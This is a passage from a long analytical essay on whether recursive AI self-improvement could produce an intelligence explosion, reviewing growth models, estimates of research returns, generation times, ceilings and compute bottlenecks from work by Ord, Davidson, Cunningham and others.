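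Ord points out that if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Whether a curve shoots up to infinity therefore has the same answer on a wide range of measures, but whether it is exponential depends on the measure. Even infinity can be an effect of the measure. Ord imagines rating a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, that time goes to infinity, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. This is physically possible, and the system may still be unable to do harder kinds of work. Another option is to avoid scales and name tasks and dates, for instance by asking when machines could design a working successor without human help.

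### Local and sustained evidence

Ord warns that, outside the simplest equations, nobody can tell from a process's returns over a finite period whether it will explode. So no amount of data could prove or disprove an explosion in the strict sense of reaching infinity. But Good's prediction only requires gains to hold up for enough generations to get from the first capable machine to one that leaves people with nothing they need to invent. A tester can reasonably ask how many generations that is and how many of them there is evidence for.

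The answer depends on the length of the record, who did the designing, and how much effort and resources they used. Moore's law is a long record, with about 25 doublings, but it counts transistors, and people achieved the doublings with steadily more effort. Turing's work is more directly about designing thinking machines, but it is a single case with a human designer. Evidence about proportionality would come from several successive generations in which machines did most of the design work, with a measure of design ability fixed beforehand and a record of the outside effort and computing power used in each. If the gains held steady over three such generations, there would be good reason to expect a similar gain in the fourth. At 10 per cent a generation, however, a total gain of a hundredfold would take another 46 generations after the first three.

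## Working out the returns to AI research

Whether gains shrink from one generation of AI to the next depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort behind the next system, but each advance also uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists have modelled similar effects since the 1990s, and several groups have recently applied their model to AI. In this model, whether gains compound depends on a single number that researchers can try to estimate.

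### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in general. In the version for AI, A stands for efficiency, meaning how much work a system of a given ability gets out of a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice the work. L stands for research labour. Efficiency then grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

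The constant δ sets how productive a single researcher is. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, they are only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.5, then once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve only half their original percentage growth.

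If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of technology keeps falling. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because the population had also grown exponentially, so there were always more people to look for the harder ideas.

AI could supply those extra researchers itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and do it as well as people. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency:

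L = C × A.

Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, everything in front of the last term is constant, and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. According to Ord, the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, when they modelled AI that speeds up Moore's law.

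Researchers usually express the condition for accelerating progress in terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β. When effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the loop, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI labour. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates.

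Ord writes r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, but below r always means research returns, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, research returns are 1.5 while Ord's r is 1.25.

### Two worked cases

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows how long later doublings take if the first takes 12 months, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, and then with the two values swapped.

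| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Research returns, r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.84 times | 1.19 times |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Thousandfold growth | about 5 years | about 25 years |
| Long run | infinite after about 75 months | growth without limit, at a falling percentage rate |

The 75 months are the sum of the doubling times (12 + 10.1 + 8.5 and so on), which equals 12 ÷ (1 − 0.84). In the other case, efficiency eventually grows roughly as the fourth power of time and never reaches a ceiling. Ord notes that diminishing returns alone cannot stop growth in this model, and regards this as a by-product of its simple equations.

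A value of r below 1 would rule out sustained acceleration, but progress could still jump when AI takes over the research, before diminishing returns start to slow it. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster at that moment, with a median of 8. If an eightfold jump happened in the slower case above, the next doubling of efficiency would take six weeks instead of a year, and each later doubling would take 1.19 times as long as the one before. Efficiency would double twelve times in less than five years, a gain of about 4,000-fold, before doublings took a year again.

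### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who compared progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. They estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad adds examples from other studies. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, but in the 2000s they got fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

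These figures are good evidence that β is above zero. But acceleration depends on whether β is greater than λ, and falling productivity doesn't show whether it is. Take Moore's law as an example. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Since the pace stayed the same while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have grown eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold.

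The standard example of ideas getting harder to find is therefore also an example of very high returns. Chip research did not become self-accelerating, because chips did not do research and people had to supply the extra effort. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity supports Thorstad's argument less than it appears to, and his case relies more on his other point, that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence.

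For the American economy as a whole, the returns look much lower. The measure of progress here is total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The central estimate in Bloom et al. implies an r of about 0.32. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) refitted the same data with a model that allows for random fluctuations and obtained about 0.25. Dividing the annual growth in productivity from 1948 to 2014 (1.41 per cent) by the annual growth in research effort (5.15 per cent) gives a similar figure, about 0.27.

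Erdil and colleagues also found a serious weakness in those data. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 67 years of figures contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. They could not exclude, at the usual level of significance, that λ was zero, which would mean that additional researchers made no difference. Anyone who assumes that researchers matter gets a fairly precise value of r, but these data do not establish that assumption. They add that critics have questioned how Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort, especially for Moore's law, so the value of 5 is also uncertain.

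### Returns in software

Software is closer to AI research than drugs or crops are. The most detailed case that Erdil and colleagues studied is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests a day. They measured efficiency gains by how much extra computing power would have produced the same rise in the program's rating, and counted a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency.

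The best fit for the years 2013 to 2024 has λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With r below 1, a chess program that could do its developers' work would improve at a slowing rate. But the estimate is little more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't exclude acceleration. The data also include a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions.

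For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one measure of progress, the average time efficiency took to double. They measured research effort by counting the people who had written papers in each field. They then started from a deliberately vague range of possible values for the returns to research and calculated how much the doubling time narrowed it.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90 per cent range |
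|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. SAT solvers have a higher r than computer vision, even though they improved much more slowly, because the number of people working on them also grew much more slowly. However, their figure for progress is the roughest. Erdil and colleagues based the two-year doubling on a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual pace of Moore's law.

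### Returns in AI research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation, it halved every four to six months. They gave most weight to language models, for which one analysis found that the computing power needed for training halved every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running models of equal ability halved every 3.6 months, though this figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of six months for both training and running.

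They compared this pace with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster, so r is probably above 1. The conclusion depends heavily on how fast the number of researchers grew. Efficiency that doubles every six months quadruples each year, so r would be 2 if research effort doubled each year, but exactly 1 if it quadrupled.

Davidson and Houlden built on that work by considering what happens once AI can replace every researcher at an AI company while the company's computing power stays fixed. In their equations, research can depend on computing power for experiments as well as on labour, and an exponent α measures how much labour counts. Returns then become λα/β. If α were 0.5, the favourable case in the first table would have an r of 0.75 instead of 1.5, and progress would slow. They also raise their estimate because the AIs doing the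 research would become smarter as well as more numerous.

Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. This probability follows almost directly from the ends of the range. They spread their credence evenly over the logarithm of r, and about 58 per cent of the range on that scale lies above 1, the threshold for acceleration. If they had chosen 0.2 as the lower end, the share would have been 44 per cent. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they do not put much faith in the specific numbers, so the 60 per cent is best read as "somewhat more likely than not".

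### The loop in September 2026

Both Forethought papers examine what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply the strengths of three links: more research effort makes AI software more efficient, more efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

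The first link is r again. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1. For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Models gain about 4.5 points for every doubling of training computing power, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

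They have almost no direct evidence about the third link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. If r is 1, the 4.5 points gained by doubling efficiency must at least double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more research effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

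Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On these figures, a doubling of efficiency adds only a little over half a doubling to research effort, so the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

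Some errors in this calculation probably make the feedback look too strong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research effort, so total effort rises by less than the engineers' productivity does. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent return would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

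The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all the later stages are included. If research effort is still tripling, that estimate would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which the 9 per cent would exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has started to grow much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume. Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak is reasonable on their central figures, but other published figures reverse it.

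Other loops could make up part of the shortfall. Better AI earns more money, which can pay for more chips and data, which in turn lead to better AI. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) analyse such connections in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Cunningham and colleagues use that paper's method to show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the strengths of the loops add together. In an invented example, a research loop with a strength of 0.7 would fizzle out alone, but economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. The economic loops work more slowly, however, because it takes time to earn the money and build the chips.

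### Why the estimates differ

The two most directly comparable estimates of r for AI are similar, at 1.2 for Davidson and Houlden and 1 for Cunningham and colleagues. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the third link. In the model of full automation, L = C × A, so doubling efficiency doubles research labour by definition. At present people still do much of the work, so doubling efficiency adds far less. Someone could accept both papers and conclude that the loop is too weak to accelerate now but would accelerate once AI did all the research.

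The estimate of r also depends on how researchers calculate it. The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as in the figures for Moore's law above. This is correct when both are growing steadily. In a young project, developers are still finding easy gains, so efficiency can grow faster than it could in the long run, which makes the ratio too high. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the more careful fit. Cunningham and colleagues use the simple method for AI, arguing that algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate. If the method overstates r for AI as much as it does for Stockfish, the true value is well below 1.

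Researchers also have to decide whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues give the example of a chess program's efficiency, which could be compared with the number of people working on the leading chess programs or on all game-playing software. In a new field the narrower group usually grows faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort means a lower r. Ignoring an input makes r too high. If experiments on larger and larger computers produced some of the progress, for example, counting only the people gives them credit for it.

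Progress is just as hard to measure, because researchers usually calculate gains in algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that extra computing power does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and co-authors, who found that pretraining algorithms had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest systems but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some improvements evidently help only in large training runs. If developers stopped adding computing power, as they do in the model, they might make less progress than the historical estimates imply. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were building large systems. With a fixed amount of computing power, they or their machines would have a reason to look for other kinds.

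The model also treats AI labour as being as good as human labour at every stage of a project. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors continued to find improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. In this experiment, at least, the returns to human work were a poor guide to what more AI work would achieve.

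Even an accurate estimate of r may not stay accurate, because AI will probably speed up some parts of the work more than others. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress in that part might accelerate for a while. But even if that part eventually needed no computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

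People could therefore easily miss the point at which the loop starts to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1. It can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be fast even when the number is below 1. In the two worked cases above, the second doubling takes 10 months if r is 1.5 and 14 months if it is 0.67. This four-month difference would be hard to see, because the 95 per cent interval for the halving time of language models' training needs runs from 5 to 14 months.

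### Efficiency is not intelligence

A in these equations measures efficiency, so it can rise without any machine becoming more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the process an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best path would presumably combine gains in efficiency and intelligence. But the model starts from AI that already does research as well as people do, so it gives no lower bound for the period before such AI exists.

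If an AI system can already outdo people at every kind of invention, the last-invention claim may need only gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more copies of the system. After ten doublings of efficiency, chips that ran a thousand copies could run about a million. But Good expected each machine to be more intelligent than the last, and that requires turning efficiency into ability.

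Eth and Davidson point out that a developer who can train a system with half the computing power can use the computing power saved to train a larger one, which will tend to be more capable. They also think that improvements in ability may have contributed even more to recent progress than improvements in efficiency. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, helped to turn text predictors into useful assistants, and a measure of efficiency captures only part of that change. Because the same researchers worked on both kinds of improvement, dividing the efficiency gains alone by all their effort would understate the returns to their research.

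Nobody can reliably convert an increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) into an increase in AI research capacity. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a millionfold increase in effective compute might let a company run a thousand times as many automated researchers, each thinking four times as fast. They would also be more capable. Davidson and Houlden calculate that if the first systems matched the best human experts, the new ones would surpass those experts by almost three times as much as the best experts surpass the median technical employee of a leading AI company.

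## Finding how fast the loop can turn and where it stops

In the growth model, every small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one, but real developers have to build, train and test a better system before it can help them. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the length of one turn of the loop, from one system to the better one it helps to build. He argues that recent models have neglected it. In his analysis, generation time determines whether an intelligence explosion could produce singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

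### Progress in separate turns

Suppose a system's ability, A, starts at 1 and grows by A² a year. If progress is continuous, the equation is dA/dt = A², and ability reaches infinity after one year. If the loop instead turns once a year, ability is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at every date. A steeper rule would not change that, because only a finite number of turns fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

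Singular growth therefore requires the turns to get shorter. Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for it. The turns must shorten so fast that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. Ability must also grow without bound over those turns, though the gain from each turn can be small and even shrink. The condition on time is the stricter one. If the first turn takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand turns take about seven and a half years, and the total keeps growing without limit. If each turn instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years.

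If a loop's turns shorten too slowly, its ability cannot reach infinity in finite time, however large the gain per turn. Ord compares two loops that both start with an ability of 1. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n years and multiplies ability by 2^A. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to ability. The second loop reaches infinity in about a century, while the first never does. But the first takes just over two years to reach a number with 620 digits, and the second takes almost nine years to reach 10. So someone who knows only that growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in finite time, can infer very little about how fast it will be in the near future.

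Ord concludes that if AI improvement does outpace every exponential curve, it will probably do so without becoming infinite at a finite date. He gives the example of an intelligence measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite, although the usual growth equation fitted to these figures would predict a singularity. Bostrom's 18-month curve also reaches infinity only because his equation leaves out generation time.

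### Solomonoff's four years

Ord takes the simplest model with shrinking generation times from a 1985 paper by Solomonoff. Computers double in speed every two years, and at some point AI systems take over the research that produces the doublings. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the AI researchers that run on them, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, so computer speed in the model becomes infinite after a total of 4 years.

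If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take the same time as before, but every later one takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and their speed then grows 16-fold each year. The table shows how the result depends on the shortest possible doubling time.

| Shortest possible turn | Long-run growth | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
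|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite at 4 years | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |
| 1 week | Doubles every week | 4.0 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 months | Sixteen-fold a year | 5.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 year | Doubles every year | 11 years | 21 years |
| 2 years (AI adds no speed) | Doubles every two years | 20 years | 40 years |

If each turn of the loop takes at least a week, people would hardly notice the difference from the infinite case until computers were already millions of times faster. They would have decades if each turn took at least a year.

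Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed less than doubles with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, successive turns take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of the first turn's time, which adds up to about 1.64 times the length of the first turn. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is infinite, but speed has to grow only slightly faster than that for the total to be finite.

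Solomonoff's model leaves out the growing research effort behind Moore's law. Ord points out that a new generation of chips also takes time to manufacture, especially if it depends on a new method. Faster AI researchers might finish their designs in an afternoon and then wait years for the chips to be made.

### How short a turn can get

Several loops contribute to AI progress, and Ord estimates that their lengths range from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. A better pretraining method takes months to develop. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

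The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord thinks the gains are very unlikely to continue for long while the model inside stays the same. Further progress would then have to come from one of the slower loops. AI could shorten those too, for instance by making training faster, but he expects each to have some minimum length.

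Experiments take time, which is one reason to expect a minimum time for each turn of the loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025) remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research organisation Epoch AI, that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

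If generation time has a minimum, and each turn improves the system by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases. While people do all the research, ability grows exponentially at the present rate. As AI takes over, the turns get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the turns reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, ability levels off as the system approaches some upper limit. If each turn adds a constant amount instead of a constant factor, growth in the third phase is linear.

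Ord's belief in a minimum is a judgement, and he doesn't estimate how long it would be. Developers could help settle this by reporting how long their loops take, and he suggests governments might require the leading companies to do so. Reports of how often AI ability doubles would not be enough, because a loop that doubles ability every month and one that quadruples it every two months have the same doubling time but different generation times.

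Even a modest reduction in generation time could matter a lot. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Ceilings

The upper limit in the last phase could lie almost anywhere above the starting point. Ord lists possible ceilings, the highest of which apply to any intelligence. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, could still lose a game if its opponent had too large an advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic events. Its resources would also be limited, because the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars and spreading to the others would be slow.

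Other limits depend on how people happen to build AI. Even the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other program for the same hardware. In some fields, training data may lack knowledge that a system needs, particularly knowledge that people never put into words. A weakness in the AI that started the process could also stop progress before it reaches any of these limits.

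Single components can reach their limits early too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the code that runs calculations on a chip already gets half of the chip's theoretical performance, research can at most double its efficiency.

An AI system could stop improving at some tasks even with unlimited computing power. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Performance may level off on tasks where nobody can reliably grade answers. The system could then become far more efficient but remain worse than people at some kinds of work.

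Thorstad focuses on hardware limits. Engineers who pack more transistors into the same area have to push more energy through it, and too much energy overheats the circuit. New semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. Better hardware also requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all these processes could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

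These are strong objections to Solomonoff's model, which depends on ever faster chips. They are weaker against a loop that improves only software, since it uses chips companies already have. The limit on transistor size also applies to each chip, so companies can still buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, much faster than Moore's law. Thorstad's points about energy and money apply to that growth, which cannot continue at that rate for long without enormous investment.

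### Can more researchers replace experiments?

The dispute over a software-only explosion is mostly about computing power for experiments. Sceptics argue that AI research is empirical. Millions of automated researchers could propose new algorithms, but they would have to test them, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many tests they could run.

Economists would ask how easily a company can replace one input with another, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. Companies then use about 2 per cent more computing power per employee if σ is 2, but only about 0.5 per cent more if σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, they keep the proportions fixed, as a taxi company does with cars and drivers. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

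A standard formula connects σ with the pace of research. If K is the computing power for experiments, L is research labour, and both have equal weight, then

pace = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If K and L both start at 1, the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times its starting value. For a σ of 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the maximum is 32 times the starting pace.

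| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the growth model. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever research returns (r) exceed 1, as before. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

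### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations of staff, wages, computing power and its price from various years between 2014 and 2024. They then calculated how computing power per employee had changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power. They found a σ of 2.58, well inside the range in which more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips.

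They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. They counted these experiments by dividing research computing power by the computing power used for training. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

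The two estimates differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As computing power became cheaper, companies bought much more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace people. But their models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, though they should have shifted towards people if people could have done the same job.

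Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, and it changed σ a lot. The second has a serious weakness in its data, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power and assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computing power. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A different constant ratio would not change the estimate of σ, but a ratio that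 changed over time could change it a lot.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of method and data. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it would limit the speed-up to about 325 times. Data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is consistent with values above and below 1. The study is therefore poor evidence that companies can freely replace experiments with researchers, and not much better evidence that they cannot.

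### Davidson's reply and the problem of scale

A few months before that study, Davidson had answered the sceptics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed out that σ is about 0.7 in American manufacturing, a value that would limit AI research to about six times its present speed. Davidson thinks 0.7 is too low for AI. Most estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but not the effect of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster.

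He adds that researchers need experiments, rather than computing power itself. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu's second version avoids this objection, because better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, and the experiments have to keep up with them. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

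This is a good argument against a σ near zero. It is weaker against a σ of about 0.8, because the companies were also hiring quickly and using far more computing power over the same years, which could have hidden a moderate bottleneck. It also assumes that small experiments are a good guide to large systems. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports contrary evidence from research at the University of Chicago that the algorithms that help large models most take the most computing power to find and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise raises the possibility that a handful of innovations that work best at large scale account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, AI researchers confined to small experiments might miss the discoveries that matter most.

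Davidson's best guess is a σ between 0.83 and 1, which allows a speed-up of at least 30 times. He bases it largely on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early. Despite any bottleneck, he sees a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

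Ho and Whitfill considered the borderline case where σ is exactly 1. The effect of adding labour then has no upper limit, but it is scaled by labour's share of research spending. They estimate that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on computing power and one third on people. If computing power stays fixed, this divides research returns by three. Their figures for OpenAI imply an r of about 0.96 before this correction and 0.32 after it, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. In this case, even a mild dependence on experiments would prevent sustained acceleration.

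They propose experiments because they think better statistics on past research will not settle the matter. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

The dispute also affects how to read forecasts that leave experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models two kinds of progress: AI becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks, and AI doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. Neither can replace the other, because people still have to do the remaining tasks if AI only becomes more efficient, and the same chips have to cover more work if it only becomes more versatile. An intelligence explosion followed in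 49 per cent of simulations based on recent trends. Tadepalli states that the model does not cover bottlenecks in experimental computing power, so the 49 per cent figure assumes that experiments are no obstacle.

### How much room the claim needs

The last-invention claim requires only that AI can improve far enough beyond the human level, so a shortage of computing power for experiments would mainly delay that improvement. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year and unlimited AI labour then makes research 32 times faster, the limit when σ is 0.83. If β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5 and the chips stay the same, efficiency grows about 150-fold in the first year but only about 12,500-fold in ten. Progress keeps slowing but never stops. In practice, companies would also keep buying chips, which would allow more experiments.

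An early ceiling would weaken the claim more. If AI levelled off at about the ability of the best human researchers, only the version of the claim that relies on cheap copies could still be true. If it levelled off below that level in some field, people would still have to invent things there, however long they waited.

Computers already outperform people at many well-defined problems, so there is little reason to expect AI to stop at the human level in every field. Whether it can surpass people is most doubtful in fields where training data are poor and nobody can quickly check an answer. It may take years to find out whether a new theory is right or a new kind of medicine works, so developers have few examples of success from which a system could learn.

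## Checking how much of AI research AI does now

Much of AI research is easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a training program runs faster or a new model scores higher on a fixed test. AI research is therefore one of the fields where machines might do without people earliest, and AI companies have strong reasons to automate it. Since 2025, these companies and a few outside groups have published measurements of how far this automation has gone. The results bear on arrival, because AI research is intellectual work in which a machine might surpass people, and on self-application, because the work produces the next machine.

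### Who writes the code

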